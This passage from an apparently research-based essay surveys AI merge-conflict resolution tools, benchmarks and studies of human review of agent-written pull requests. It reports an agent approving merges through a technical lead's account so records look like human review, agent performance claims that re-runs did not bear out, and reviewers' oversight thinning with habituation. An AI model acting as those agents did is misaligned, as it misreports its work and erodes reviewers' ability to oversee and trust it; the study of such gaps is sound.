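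Most commercial products are somewhere in between. Copilot starts when a user asks. CodeRabbit's feature is on by default but runs only after a user comments or ticks a box. GitLab's design document *Resolve conflict with Duo* proposes an agent that shows its plan and edits nothing until the user approves it. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* describes PR Steward, an Anthropic agent in beta that resolves conflicts, repairs failing checks and responds to review comments. Once an administrator enables it for a repository, it can work on pull requests without a developer asking each time.

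| Design | What starts it | Safeguard against a bad resolution | Can it merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust Forge's bot | A new conflict | Leaves the conflict to the author | No |
| GitLab's proposed agent | A user's click | User approves a plan first | No |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | A user's comment | Build and tests before the push | No |
| CodeRabbit | A comment or ticked box | Build and lint; declines some conflicts | No |
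| PR Steward | Automatic where enabled | Comment after each push on how to undo it | No |
| *Merge review*'s steward | A finished task | Its own review, and tests if configured | Yes |

GitLab's plan is useful mainly because it shows users what has to be decided before they see a resolution. At high confidence, the agent proposes one resolution. At medium confidence, it offers alternatives, such as running two login methods in sequence or putting them in separate classes. At low confidence, as with changes to payment logic, it recommends manual review and offers to explain what each branch did. A developer who had to choose between 5000 and 10000 would at least know that a choice existed. The document's figure of fewer than 5% of resolutions needing correction is a target, not a result, and the plan depends on the agent estimating its own confidence accurately.

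CodeRabbit's refusals have the same weakness. Its agent declines conflicts in security-critical code, such as logins, encryption and access control, and conflicts between business rules that can't both hold. If it declines one file, it commits nothing for the others either, and posts a comment with the reason. This prevents a half-finished merge, but a developer then has to resolve the declined file by hand and restart the agent for the rest. Sopala (2026) writes in *Introducing Resolve Merge Conflicts* that the company deliberately set a high bar for declining so that the agent resolves the vast majority of conflicts. The timeout isn't security-critical, and the agent won't decline that conflict if it doesn't detect the disagreement behind it.

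PR Steward relies on people noticing mistakes afterwards. Its comments explain what it changed and how to undo it, and a developer can stop it with the comment `@claude stop`. Undoing a push to a side branch is easy, and Help Net Security reports that PR Steward can't approve or merge anything. Anthropic offers approvals through a separate agent. But undo instructions only help if someone reads them before the merge, and when many pull requests are open, the comments add to the review work.

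### When the resolution comes after the approval

An agent that can't merge can still change what gets merged. In the earlier example, a reviewer approved a pull request on Monday and an agent altered it on Tuesday. The agent may have changed two lines of imports or dropped a security fix, and the green approval mark looks the same either way.

The setting that dismisses stale approvals closes this gap. GitHub stores the state of the diff at the moment of approval, so a new push, a click on the button that updates the branch from main, or the merge of a related pull request can cancel the approval. The changes announced in GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) also closed another gap. Previously, someone could create a merge commit on their own machine, add unreviewed changes to it and push it to a protected branch. With the stricter settings on, GitHub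 now rejects a merge commit created locally unless its contents exactly match the merge GitHub would have made.

OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends dismissing stale approvals, because buggy or malicious code could otherwise be added between approval and merge. The merge bot for NixOS's package collection similarly counts only approvals of the newest commit.

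The drawback is repeated reviewing. Bazarova's *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my pipeline* describes a team that approves several pull requests, merges the first and finds that GitHub has invalidated the approvals on all the others, though nobody edited them. If this happened after every merge, ten pull requests would need at least 19 approvals, ten at the start and one more for each of the nine that wait. A team that re-approved every open pull request after each merge would need 55. This is close to the worst case, because GitHub says it preserves approvals in most situations where a changed base introduces nothing new. But in the discussion thread *Can not merge pull requests after approval*, users report losing approvals without any new commits. One team there avoided the problem by turning off the setting that dismisses approvals, which also removes the protection against a conflict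 resolution that an agent adds after approval.

Some of these repeat reviews are avoidable. Atlassian's *We are introducing a new premium merge condition in the repository settings* describes a Bitbucket option that keeps approvals when an update, such as a reworded commit message, leaves the diff unchanged. The option rightly doesn't cover resolutions that change the diff. For pull requests with many reviewers, GitHub suggests keeping the old approvals but requiring someone other than the last person who pushed to approve the latest version. Only one person then has to check the resolution, although GitHub considers dismissing all the old approvals safer if a team worries about someone slipping in unapproved code.

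A reviewer can check a four-line resolution without rereading 600 lines. Git's `--remerge-diff` option repeats the automatic merge and shows only how the committed result differs from it. Unlike the default view, it includes conflicts where the agent picked one side. If a platform showed reviewers this view whenever an agent resolved a conflict, a second approval would take much less work.

*mergedog* (ezyang, 2026), a post drafted with Claude by a maintainer of the machine-learning library PyTorch, describes a small program that takes over an outside contributor's pull request once a maintainer has approved it. The approval covers the exact state of the files at that moment, and the program halts if an untrusted person pushes anything afterwards. If the pull request's base is more than a week old, the program merges main into it and hands any conflicts to Claude. The program counts its own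 commits as trusted, so they need no new approval. When the checks pass, it posts a summary of each Claude session and waits for a person to give the merge command.

This saves a lot of time. In one case, Claude fixed a crash and a formatting error in about four minutes, which spared the maintainers a days-long exchange with the contributor. The design also guards well against an outsider who adds bad code after approval. It protects much less against Claude resolving a conflict incorrectly, because the person who gives the merge command can rely on the summary without reading the code.

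## How often automatic resolutions are right

In published experiments on real conflicts, the best language models matched the developer's resolution roughly 50–60% of the time. They were probably right more often, because some of their other resolutions were also acceptable. But most of these experiments used older models and small, isolated conflicts, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often a current agent would resolve a whole merge correctly.

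### Merge-Bench

*Merge-Bench* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) is the broadest test. It contains 7,938 conflicting hunks from 1,439 public repositories in 11 programming languages, recreated by replaying old merges with Git. A model receives both sides of the conflict, the base version, and up to 20 lines of code before and after. It can write a resolution or, if the developers' intent is unclear, return the conflict unchanged. The benchmark treats the code the developer committed as the correct answer, and a model's answer counts as a match if its code is the same, ignoring comments and spacing.

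| Model | Java: same code | Java: different code | All languages: same code | All languages: different code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5% | 34.1% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| LLMergeJ | 58.9% | 35.5% | Java only | Java only |
| o3 Pro | 54.3% | 35.1% | 45.1% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.2% | 27.6% | 44.8% | 34.5% |
| Grok 4 | 39.7% | 17.9% | 31.7% | 20.9% |

Nearly all the remaining answers left the conflict in place. Schesch and Ernst also ran Llama 4 Maverick and several Qwen and DeepSeek models on the Java conflicts, and the best of these, as released, matched the developer 43% of the time. They summarize the results as less than 60% for the best models. That holds across all languages, although Gemini slightly exceeded that on Java, which was one of the easier languages, while C was among the hardest.

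The commercial models in the table date from 2025, so today's models would probably score higher. But Schesch and Ernst dropped every hunk with more than 20 lines on either side, which they say may exclude some of the hardest problems. The commercial models' training data also almost certainly included the developers' finished code, though probably not the conflicts themselves.

Schesch and Ernst argue that a wrong resolution is worse for a developer than an unresolved conflict, and that every model they tested does more harm than good if a wrong resolution does twice as much harm as a correct one does good. Their table shows one narrow exception. Grok 4 comes out slightly ahead on Java, where 39.7 resolutions per hundred match the developer's code and 17.9 differ from it, but it falls behind across all languages. By the same calculation, Gemini does worse than Grok even though it matches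 the developer far more often. The right ratio depends on whether somebody reads the resolution before it merges, because a bad one may only waste ten minutes if somebody does but may cause an outage if nobody does.

### Rewarding a model for guessing

LLMergeJ is a small model that Schesch and Ernst trained themselves, with a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each of 3,424 Java conflicts from other repositories, the model writes 16 answers, and a program scores them:

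- 1 point for exactly the developer's text;
- 0.5 for the same code with different comments or spacing;
- 0.1 for leaving the conflict in place;
- 0 for anything else.

(Every answer can also earn fixed points for showing its reasoning and for correct formatting.) The method then compares each answer with the other 15:

```
advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16
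```

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of the 16 answers reproduces the developer's text, training strongly reinforces it. If none does but a few leave the conflict in place, their reward of 0.1 is above the average, so the model learns to leave similar conflicts in place.

However, 0.1 is a small reward for leaving a conflict in place. Guessing yields a higher average reward whenever the chance of an exact match is above 10%, so the model does better by guessing even if it is wrong eight times out of nine. This probably explains why LLMergeJ left only 5.6% of conflicts in place. Schesch and Ernst note that a different reward would make it less aggressive.

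Before training, the model matched the developer on 13.4% of the Java conflicts and returned most of the others. After training, it matched on 58.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy the developers' answers, got a similar-sized model to 44.7%, even though Schesch and Ernst chose the fine-tuning settings using the test data.

### A model as judge

Comparing a resolution's text with the developer's misses correct resolutions that use different code. Shen (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, instead had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge whether each resolution was an acceptable equivalent of the developer's. To check the judge against people, Shen first had it grade 292 outputs of five older merge tools from ConflictBench, an existing collection that includes human verdicts. The judge was stricter than people. It accepted 117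 outputs, all of which people had approved, and rejected 175, including 64 that people had approved.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then resolved Java conflicts from the same collection. After each attempt, a program checked that no conflict markers remained, that the file was valid Java and that nothing was declared twice. It sent any errors back to the model, which had up to four more tries. On the 49 conflicts where the two sides were truly incompatible, the judge accepted 27 resolutions from GPT-5.4 (55%) and 29 from Gemini (59%, counting two empty answers as failures). With so few conflicts, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the difference is too small to show that either model is better.

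AutoMerge, the best of the older tools, reached 37%. These tools often produced no resolution, but the judge accepted 17 of the 31 that JDime, another of them, did produce, about the same rate as for GPT-5.4. The models' advantage is that they always produce something. Shen thinks a developer gains more from a proposal for every conflict than from slightly better proposals for a few. That seems right if the developer reads them. If nobody does, JDime beats GPT-5.4 on the two-to-one scoring above, with 17 matches and 14 mismatches against 27 and 22.

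Shen describes 55% as a conservative floor. If the judge rejected good resolutions from the models as often as it did with the older tools, GPT-5.4 would have been right on about 42 of the 49 conflicts, or 85%. This is a big assumption, because the models write different kinds of answers from those tools. The 55% could also be too high. The judge had accepted no bad resolutions from the older tools, but across the whole study it accepted four of the five resolutions that failed the check for valid structure. Shen concludes that an ordinary program should do this check.

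### Most resolutions contain no new code

In one of Shen's examples, from the Java project MyBatis, the developer kept only the right-hand side of the conflict. Both models combined the two sides in a reasonable way, but failed because the result did not match the developer's resolution. A rule that always picks the right-hand side would have succeeded.

Developers very often resolve a conflict by keeping one side. *LLM-based vs. Search-based Merge Conflict Resolution* (Campos Junior and Murta, 2026) cites the study of 2,731 Java projects mentioned earlier (Ghiotto et al., 2020), which found that 87% of resolutions use only lines already present in the two versions. The other 13% contain new code. About 9% of all resolutions mix lines from both sides in a non-trivial way, so in roughly 78% the developer kept one version whole or put one after the other.

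This makes the task sound easier than it is. In the timeout conflict, both candidate lines already exist, and the difficulty is knowing whether users leave after six seconds. When a developer mixes lines, the number of possible combinations is also a problem. Campos Junior and colleagues (2024) point out in *How code composition strategies affect merge conflict resolution?* that this number tends to grow exponentially. If two versions have five different lines each, and a resolution can use any of them but must keep each version's lines in their original order, there are 15,525 possibilities. With ten lines each, there are about 650 million. Many of these are obvious nonsense to a programmer, but a program needs some way to recognize them.

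Campos Junior and Murta tested two ways of finding the right mixture of lines. Their search program, SBCR, starts with a random selection, adds, removes or moves one line at a time, and keeps any change that improves its score. When it can't improve the score further, it starts again from another random selection. The score is the selection's average textual similarity to the two versions, so it doesn't take into account what the code does. The other method, MergeGen, is a language model trained on past resolutions.

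MergeGen exactly reproduced the developer's resolution in 55% of 2,439 Java conflicts that developers had resolved by combining lines, and SBCR did so in 19.6%. SBCR gives higher scores to resolutions that balance the two sides, but developers often want to keep much more of one side than the other. In one case the developer kept a single line from a block that the other branch had deleted, while SBCR kept almost the whole block.

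SBCR did better in some cases where MergeGen returned nothing, cut its answer short or mishandled text in languages other than English. Many of these failures occurred because MergeGen is a small model from 2023, which Campos Junior and Murta retrained on a desktop computer with tight limits on conflict length. The comparison shows that learned patterns beat textual similarity, but it is weak evidence of how a current model would do.

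### Relevant code is often somewhere else

Merge-Bench gives a model only the lines next to the conflict, but the lines that explain it may be in another file. *Rover* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to find those lines before the model starts work. The system maps which functions, variables and types depend on one another, including across files. It then selects the changes on both branches that are connected to the conflict and adds them to the prompt.

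In one example, two branches edit the same start-up function, one to improve its error handling and the other to add a preparation step. A model given only the function often keeps one edit and drops the other. Rover also finds that each branch added a field to the same data structure in a different file, one for error states and one for performance monitoring. With this extra information, the model identifies two independent features and keeps both.

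Zhang and colleagues tested Rover on conflicts from 8,284 merges in C, Java and Python, using the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. With 20 neighbouring lines as context, the model's resolutions averaged 60.1 out of 100 for character-level similarity to the developer's. With Rover's context, the average rose to 68.1.

But similar code can still be wrong. The conditions `total > 100` and `total >= 100` differ by one character, and a shop that mixes them up charges some customers for delivery by mistake. Zhang and colleagues therefore put 300 of Rover's resolutions back into their files, checked the syntax with a program and compared the meaning by hand. They accepted 78 of the 100 with high similarity, 59 of the 100 with medium similarity and 2 of the 100 with low similarity. Similarity is thus a fair guide to which resolutions are hopeless, and a poor guide to which ones a team can merge unread. (The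 139 acceptable resolutions don't give an overall success rate, because the sample took equal numbers from each group and used the best of ten attempts.)

More context also stopped helping after a point. When Rover followed dependencies up to ten steps from the conflict instead of four, similarity fell from 68.1 to 65.8. In one case from Python's source code, most of the extra material was irrelevant calls to the function in question. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with Rover than with the neighbouring lines, partly because it sometimes tried to resolve a piece of background code instead of the conflict. An agent that reads much of the repository before it starts could have the same problem, but the experiments did not compare Rover with an agent that does its own searching.

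### What a mismatch means

The best evidence on how often a resolution that differs from the committed one is still acceptable comes from a study of an older model, MergeBERT. In *Program Merge Conflict Resolution via Neural Transformers* (2021), which introduced the model, 25 professional developers judged its suggestions for 122 of their own recent conflicts. The researchers chose only conflicts where none of MergeBERT's top three suggestions matched the committed resolution, so exact matching would have counted all of them as failures. The developers found an acceptable suggestion for 66 of them, or 54%.

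Most of these suggestions did the same thing as the developer's code in a slightly different form. In one conflict, for example, both branches had renamed a variable, and the developer had no preference between the names. In ten others, the developer had added an unrelated change to the merge, which no one could expect a model to reproduce. Of the 56 conflicts without an acceptable suggestion, 20 needed information that wasn't in either conflicting file, such as a project-wide setting that made a check unnecessary.

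If 54% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mismatches in Merge-Bench were also acceptable, its score across all languages would rise from about 53% to 75%. That is probably too high, because MergeBERT had three attempts at each conflict and Merge-Bench already ignores differences in comments and spacing. The true figure is likely between the two, but even at 75%, a quarter of resolutions would be wrong, which is far too many to merge without review.

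### How often people get it wrong

Scoring against a developer's commit also treats the developer's mistakes as correct, so a model that avoids them loses points. Two participants in the MergeBERT study discovered bugs in their own merges when they saw the model's suggestions, although nobody had asked them to look for any.

Mori and Hashimoto (2026), in *On the Correctness of Software Merge*, define a correct merge as valid code that contains every edit from both sides and nothing else, with shared edits applied once. Of 2,582 Java conflicts that developers had resolved by hand, 711 resolutions (28%) fail this definition. Resolving the timeout conflict by choosing 10000 would also fail, because it loses the edit to 5000, so the 28% is not a human error rate. In nearly all of the 100 failures that Mori and Hashimoto inspected, developers had kept one or both sides unchanged or added code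 of their own. Only 15 of the 2,582 resolutions (0.6%) were plainly broken, for example by conflict markers left in the file, but that count excludes subtler mistakes.

In the same study, developers met the definition in 1,871 of the 2,582 conflicts, and the researchers' own merge tool, designed around the definition, met it in 1,652. In a larger experiment from the study, Git merged 31,533 files without reporting a conflict, and 40 of the results (about 0.1%) failed the definition. That rate gives an idea of the standard teams already expect from unattended merging. Git's real error rate is higher, because the definition, like any rule about text, misses most semantic conflicts. Still, no language model has come close to 0.1% on the conflicts that Git can't resolve.

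Those conflicts are harder for people too. Brindescu and colleagues (2020) studied 143 open-source projects and found that code involved in a merge conflict was twice as likely to have a bug as other code, and 26 times as likely if the conflict needed manual intervention. Some of those bugs probably came from bad resolutions, but we can't tell how many, because complicated code that many people edit is prone to both bugs and conflicts.

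None of these studies makes the comparison we need, in which a model and a developer who hadn't worked on either branch resolve the same conflicts, and someone judges both answers without knowing which is which. Two developers wouldn't always resolve a conflict the same way either. If they agree on only 70% of conflicts, a model that matches the first developer on 60% is doing quite well, but if they agree on 95%, it is doing badly. The model's disadvantage is probably largest when authors resolve conflicts with their own code, because they usually know why they wrote it, and smaller when a maintainer merges the work of strangers.

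### From one hunk to a whole merge

A merge is right only if every hunk in it is resolved correctly. If a model resolves each hunk correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets a merge of *k* hunks right with probability *q* to the power *k*. At 60% per hunk, a model gets a three-hunk merge right about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216), and at 75% per hunk, about 42% of the time. To get half of these merges right, it needs about 79% per hunk.

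Hunks in the same merge aren't independent. Easy hunks probably occur together, and so do hard ones. For example, two branches might both add imports to a dozen files, creating many easy hunks. This makes fully correct merges more common than the formula implies. In the extreme case, where all the hunks in a merge succeed or fail together, 60% of three-hunk merges would be fully correct.

But hunks can also depend on each other, which scoring them in isolation can't measure. It Will Never Work in Theory's *On the Nature of Merge Conflicts* (2021), a summary of the 2,731-project research, explains that the choice made for a function's definition should guide how a developer resolves conflicts in the calls to it. A model given each hunk separately may keep the new definition in one place and an old call in another. Each choice can look sensible alone, but together they break the program. *Evaluation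 of Version Control Merge Tools* (2024), by Schesch, Ernst and colleagues, therefore judges whole merges, counting one as correct only if no conflict remains and the project's tests pass.

### Agents that run tests and try again

A current agent can search the rest of the repository, resolve related hunks together and run the tests, which the models in Merge-Bench couldn't do. *The Specification Gap*, a 2026 paper on agents that build software together, gives a small example of how much the extra information can matter. Two agents had written incompatible versions of the same program component, one storing its data as lists and the other as dictionaries, and a third agent had to merge them. Its merged version passed 30 of 31 tests when it had the full specification, but only 2 when it had just a report listing the conflicts. The exact numbers mean little because this was a single component.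 The conflict report was accurate but didn't help, because the agent needed a description of what the code was supposed to do.

Retrying helps more when the tests catch more of the wrong resolutions. If each attempt is right 60% of the time and the tests reject half of the wrong ones, then out of 100 attempts, 60 right and 20 wrong ones will pass. An agent that retries until the tests pass will therefore be right 75% of the time. If the tests instead reject nine in ten wrong attempts, it will be right 94% of the time. Retrying doesn't help with the timeout, because the tests pass with any number. Shen's experiment doesn't show how much tests would help, because its retries relied only on checks of the code's structure.

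Several benchmarks run both agents and tests, but they mostly measure something other than how well agents resolve conflicts. *CooperBench* (2026) examines whether agents can cooperate, and it gives any conflicts between their changes to a tiny model trained only for trivial clean-up. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tests a more recent agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, on 85 tasks, but uses the same resolver. It also combines the agents' work in three ways and counts a task as passed if any of the three results passes the tests. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) runs hidden tests on agents' changes that Git has merged without a conflict, so it measures semantic conflicts and involves no conflict resolution.

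None of these studies reports how often a late-2026 agent with access to the whole repository and its tests resolves real conflicts correctly. GitGoodBench, which Schesch and Ernst cite, comes closest because it tests agents' use of Git and includes about 337 merge problems, but it dates from May 2025.

A team could estimate how often an agent resolves conflicts correctly in its own code by replaying a few hundred past merges, much as Levin plans to do with Torvalds's resolutions. The agent would have to work in a copy of the repository without later history, or it could look up the answer. Where its resolution differs from the committed one, developers could then compare the two without knowing which is which. This would also reveal some of the developers' mistakes and give the team the human error rate that the published studies lack.

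## What human review catches, and how often agents' code gets it

A quarter or more of automatic resolutions may be wrong, so catching those mistakes before the code merges depends largely on reviewers. But finding mistakes is only part of a reviewer's job, and most agent-written pull requests in popular public repositories have no recorded human review.

### What review is for

Suppose an agent resolves the timeout conflict by choosing 10000. A reviewer may find a defect. For example, this part of the program may measure the timeout in seconds, so it would now wait almost three hours. The reviewer can also ask whether the change is wanted and fits the rest of the program. Perhaps uploads should have their own setting, or the team plans to replace the upload code next month. Review also ensures that a second person knows the timeout changed, and the approval records that somebody accepted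 the change, which an auditor may ask about later.

A team can get some of these benefits without the others. Someone who approves a change without reading it creates only the record. A colleague who reads the change a week after it merges learns as much about the code as a reviewer would, but too late to keep the change from merging. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge transfer, onboarding, team awareness and governance as purposes of review besides finding defects, so a tool that finds bugs better than people do would replace only part of review.

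### Research from before coding agents

The classic research on how well people do these jobs dates mostly from 2009 to 2018 and covers code written by people. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarizes much of it. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) found that most defects raised in company and student reviews affected how easy the code was to understand and change, rather than what it visibly did. Beller and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in two open-source projects. At Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found that reviews spread knowledge, kept the team aware of changes and produced alternative solutions. Reviewers mainly struggled to understand the change.

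The first two studies count what reviews turned up, so they don't show that reviewers are bad at finding bugs. Functional bugs may be a small share of the findings because reviewers missed them or because authors and tests had already removed most of them. The counts also don't reflect importance, since one comment that stops a shop from charging customers twice is worth more than a dozen about variable names.

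Studies that follow code after release give a better idea of what review prevents. McIntosh and colleagues (2014) found more defects after release where a smaller share of changes had been reviewed. Thongtanunam and colleagues (2016) found that a module's defects were strongly related to the share of its reviewers who had no expertise in it. Both results are correlations, and a hurried team may both skip reviews and write worse code. Still, they fit with Bosu and colleagues' (2015) finding that the share of useful review comments rises during a reviewer's first year and falls as a change touches more files. Review seems to work best when the change is small and the reviewer knows the code.

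Experienced reviewers can draw on their knowledge of code that a change doesn't touch. Farrag measured this by running a program on 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories, and found that 6.5% named an existing function, file or other item outside the change. For example, a reviewer of an agent's documentation edit pointed out that people more commonly use a different function, which was defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. The true share is probably higher, because the program misses many references. A comment such as "we agreed to drop this feature" also names no code. The odds that a comment referred to outside code rose by about 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the repository. Farrag found a similar pattern for people's pull requests and no robust sign that repository size matters more for agents'.

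### Passing tests as a standard for merging

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is the most direct check of whether passing tests makes code good enough to merge. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. An agent writes a fix for an issue, and an automated grader runs tests on it. Four maintainers of three of these projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 agent-written fixes, most of which had passed the grader, and 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had merged. METR didn't tell the maintainers which fixes were written by agents.

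The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted therefore scores 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the grader, and roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, maintainers accepted between a third and a half as many fixes as the grader did. If 60 out of 100 fixes passed the tests, maintainers would accept 20 to 30, for an adjusted score of roughly 29% to 44%.

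Maintainers rejected fixes for poor code quality, for breaking other code and for failing to solve the original problem. The last two are the strongest evidence against merging on tests alone, because the code had already passed the tests. Poor quality, such as verbose code, may be fine in a prototype, but in a library like scikit-learn someone has to maintain that code for years.

The one-half figure probably won't apply to a team using current agents. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is about a year old. Each agent had one attempt, whereas contributors normally get comments and try again, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems. The maintainers also had no CI checks, which in a real project would have caught some style errors and perhaps some broken code before review. But METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured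 the agents. Even if the gap has since narrowed, the study gives good reason not to assume that code that passes tests is ready to merge.

The maintainers also rejected nearly a third of the 47 human fixes that their own projects had once accepted, which shows how much reviewers disagree. With so few fixes, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, and the projects' standards may have changed since. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. A rejected agent fix may therefore have needed only a small correction, and another reviewer might have accepted it unchanged.

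### Approving a claim without checking it

Maintainers also approve code that doesn't do what its description promises. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 pull requests in which agents fixed performance problems, such as slow queries or repeated calculations. Maintainers merged 57% of the closed requests. The researchers re-ran 30 of the merged fixes and found that 18 delivered the improvement by their criterion, 3 fell short of the claim, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

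One pull request in the study shows how this can happen even with attentive reviewers. The agent Devin claimed to have cut the time for a calculation in the scheduling program Cal.com from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds, and added a test that failed if it took longer than two seconds. Within three minutes a maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one second. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after it was opened. Nobody reported repeating the measurement, and a test with a one-second limit can't confirm that the calculation takes 70 milliseconds.

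Rejected fixes did worse when Qi and colleagues re-ran them. Only 6 of 23 claims held up, so maintainers may be choosing better than chance. But the success rates aren't directly comparable, because the researchers selected the two groups differently and tested the rejected fixes in a three-run pilot, mostly on workloads that agents had built.

History was the best predictor of acceptance. Maintainers accepted 31–37% of fixes from agents with the weakest record in a repository and 70% from those with the strongest. Acceptance also rose from 33% to 84% with the share of other agent pull requests that the repository had merged before. Adding tests made no difference. Research from 2014, cited by Qi and colleagues, found that a human contributor's earlier contact with a project also raised the chance of acceptance more than tests did. Trusting a contributor who has done well before is often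 reasonable, but a good record doesn't show whether a particular fix makes the program faster.

Agents also describe validation of their changes less often than people do, which gives maintainers less to check. Qi and colleagues cite a comparison by Peng and colleagues (2026), in which 45.7% of 324 agent-written performance pull requests described some validation, compared with 63.6% of 83 written by people.

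### How much review agents' code receives

Most of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) uses it to count who left review comments in repositories with at least 100 stars (similar to bookmarks). The paper also compares agents' and people's pull requests within repositories that had both.

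| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests, all repositories | Agents' pull requests, shared repositories | People's pull requests, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Agents only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| People only | 4% | 6% | 17% |
| Both | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| Any person | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In the shared repositories, 71% of agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but 58% of the reviewed ones had comments only from other agents. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of all agents' pull requests, nearly the same share as for pull requests written by people. Many of these projects don't seem to record human review of anyone's code, so the low share doesn't mean they exempt agents in particular.

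About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Most of the rest fell into a category called human review, which also includes comments like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). The 30% therefore overstates how often somebody wrote an assessment of the code.

*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) appears to contradict this. In 78.9% of 25,264 agent pull requests from the same dataset, one developer both reviewed the agent's work and added commits. (The count given for this group, 19,488, would be 77.1%.) In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the code without changing it. These shares seem incompatible with the finding that 61% had no recorded review.

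The categories probably explain the difference. Each of Raida's five patterns includes at least one human reviewer, so none fits a pull request that nobody reviewed. Raida also identifies participants from the records of who merged or closed each pull request. If a developer merged an agent's work without commenting, the pull request would probably count as having a lone reviewer in Raida's study and as unreviewed in the other. The 78.9% figure is good evidence that one person usually handles an agent's pull request, but it shows very little about how carefully that person read it.

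Raida found almost the same merge rate with one person involved (81.2%) as with several (80.3%), according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*. These rates don't show whether a second reviewer helps, because single reviewers mostly handled new features, groups mostly handled fixes, and the data don't include later bugs or reverts. A second reviewer can also improve a change that would have been merged anyway.

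### Why the samples disagree

Small differences in how human review is defined can greatly change the results. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta and colleagues, 2026) also used AIDev, but only closed pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars. Peralta's team excluded only those without any human comment as unreviewed, which left 9,799 of 11,048 (89%) as "human-reviewed". In Duma and colleagues' wider sample, 16% had human participation. Bigger projects probably review more, but a gap this large suggests that the two teams were also counting different things.

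The share of pull requests without human review also depends on whether the sample includes unmerged work. Duma and colleagues didn't limit their count to merged pull requests, so it may include unwanted changes that a project ignored and never let into main. Agarwal and colleagues tracked merged pull requests from a different collection over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the share for people's merged pull requests, which stayed at about 14%. This evidence is more recent than most of the rest, and it suggests that the 2025 figures partly reflect an early period when developers were experimenting.

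But Agarwal and colleagues also found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Both choices are defensible, because reading code written by something else is better than checking one's own work, but the developer may share the mistake that caused the bug. Someone who told the agent to give free delivery above 100 euros, when the company's rule is 100 or more, will probably think `total > 100` is correct.

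Comment counts are also an unreliable measure of human review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests drew more comments than people's, and suggests that reviewers engage with them more actively, but Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' pull requests than of people's. In the shared repositories that Duma and colleagues studied, agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests, so a count that includes agents' comments can be high even if no person read the code.

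### What a record can and can't prove

Someone may have reviewed a change even if no review was recorded. A maintainer who downloads a change, runs it, reads every line and merges it without comment can leave the same history as one who merges it unread. Duma and colleagues put both in the "no review" group because their data didn't distinguish the two cases. Developers can also do much of the checking before the pull request exists, by reading and correcting the agent's work on their own machines.

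A complete record of approvals doesn't prove that people reviewed the code, either. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a fintech startup where Manji is technical lead. From 3 October, all 263 merges into main, excluding those by dependency bots, had an approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 of them (27%), the only such approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions and the agent had made the others, but nobody recorded which were which. A researcher who had only GitHub's data would count all 71 as reviewed by a person.

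The 27% comes from one small company, so we can't use it to estimate how common the practice is elsewhere. It does show that GitHub surveys can err in both directions, and we can't tell from the published figures which error is larger.

### Do reviewers get used to agents?

How much attention reviewers pay may also change with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while the effort they put into comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, and approval of people's code in the same repositories fell over the period.

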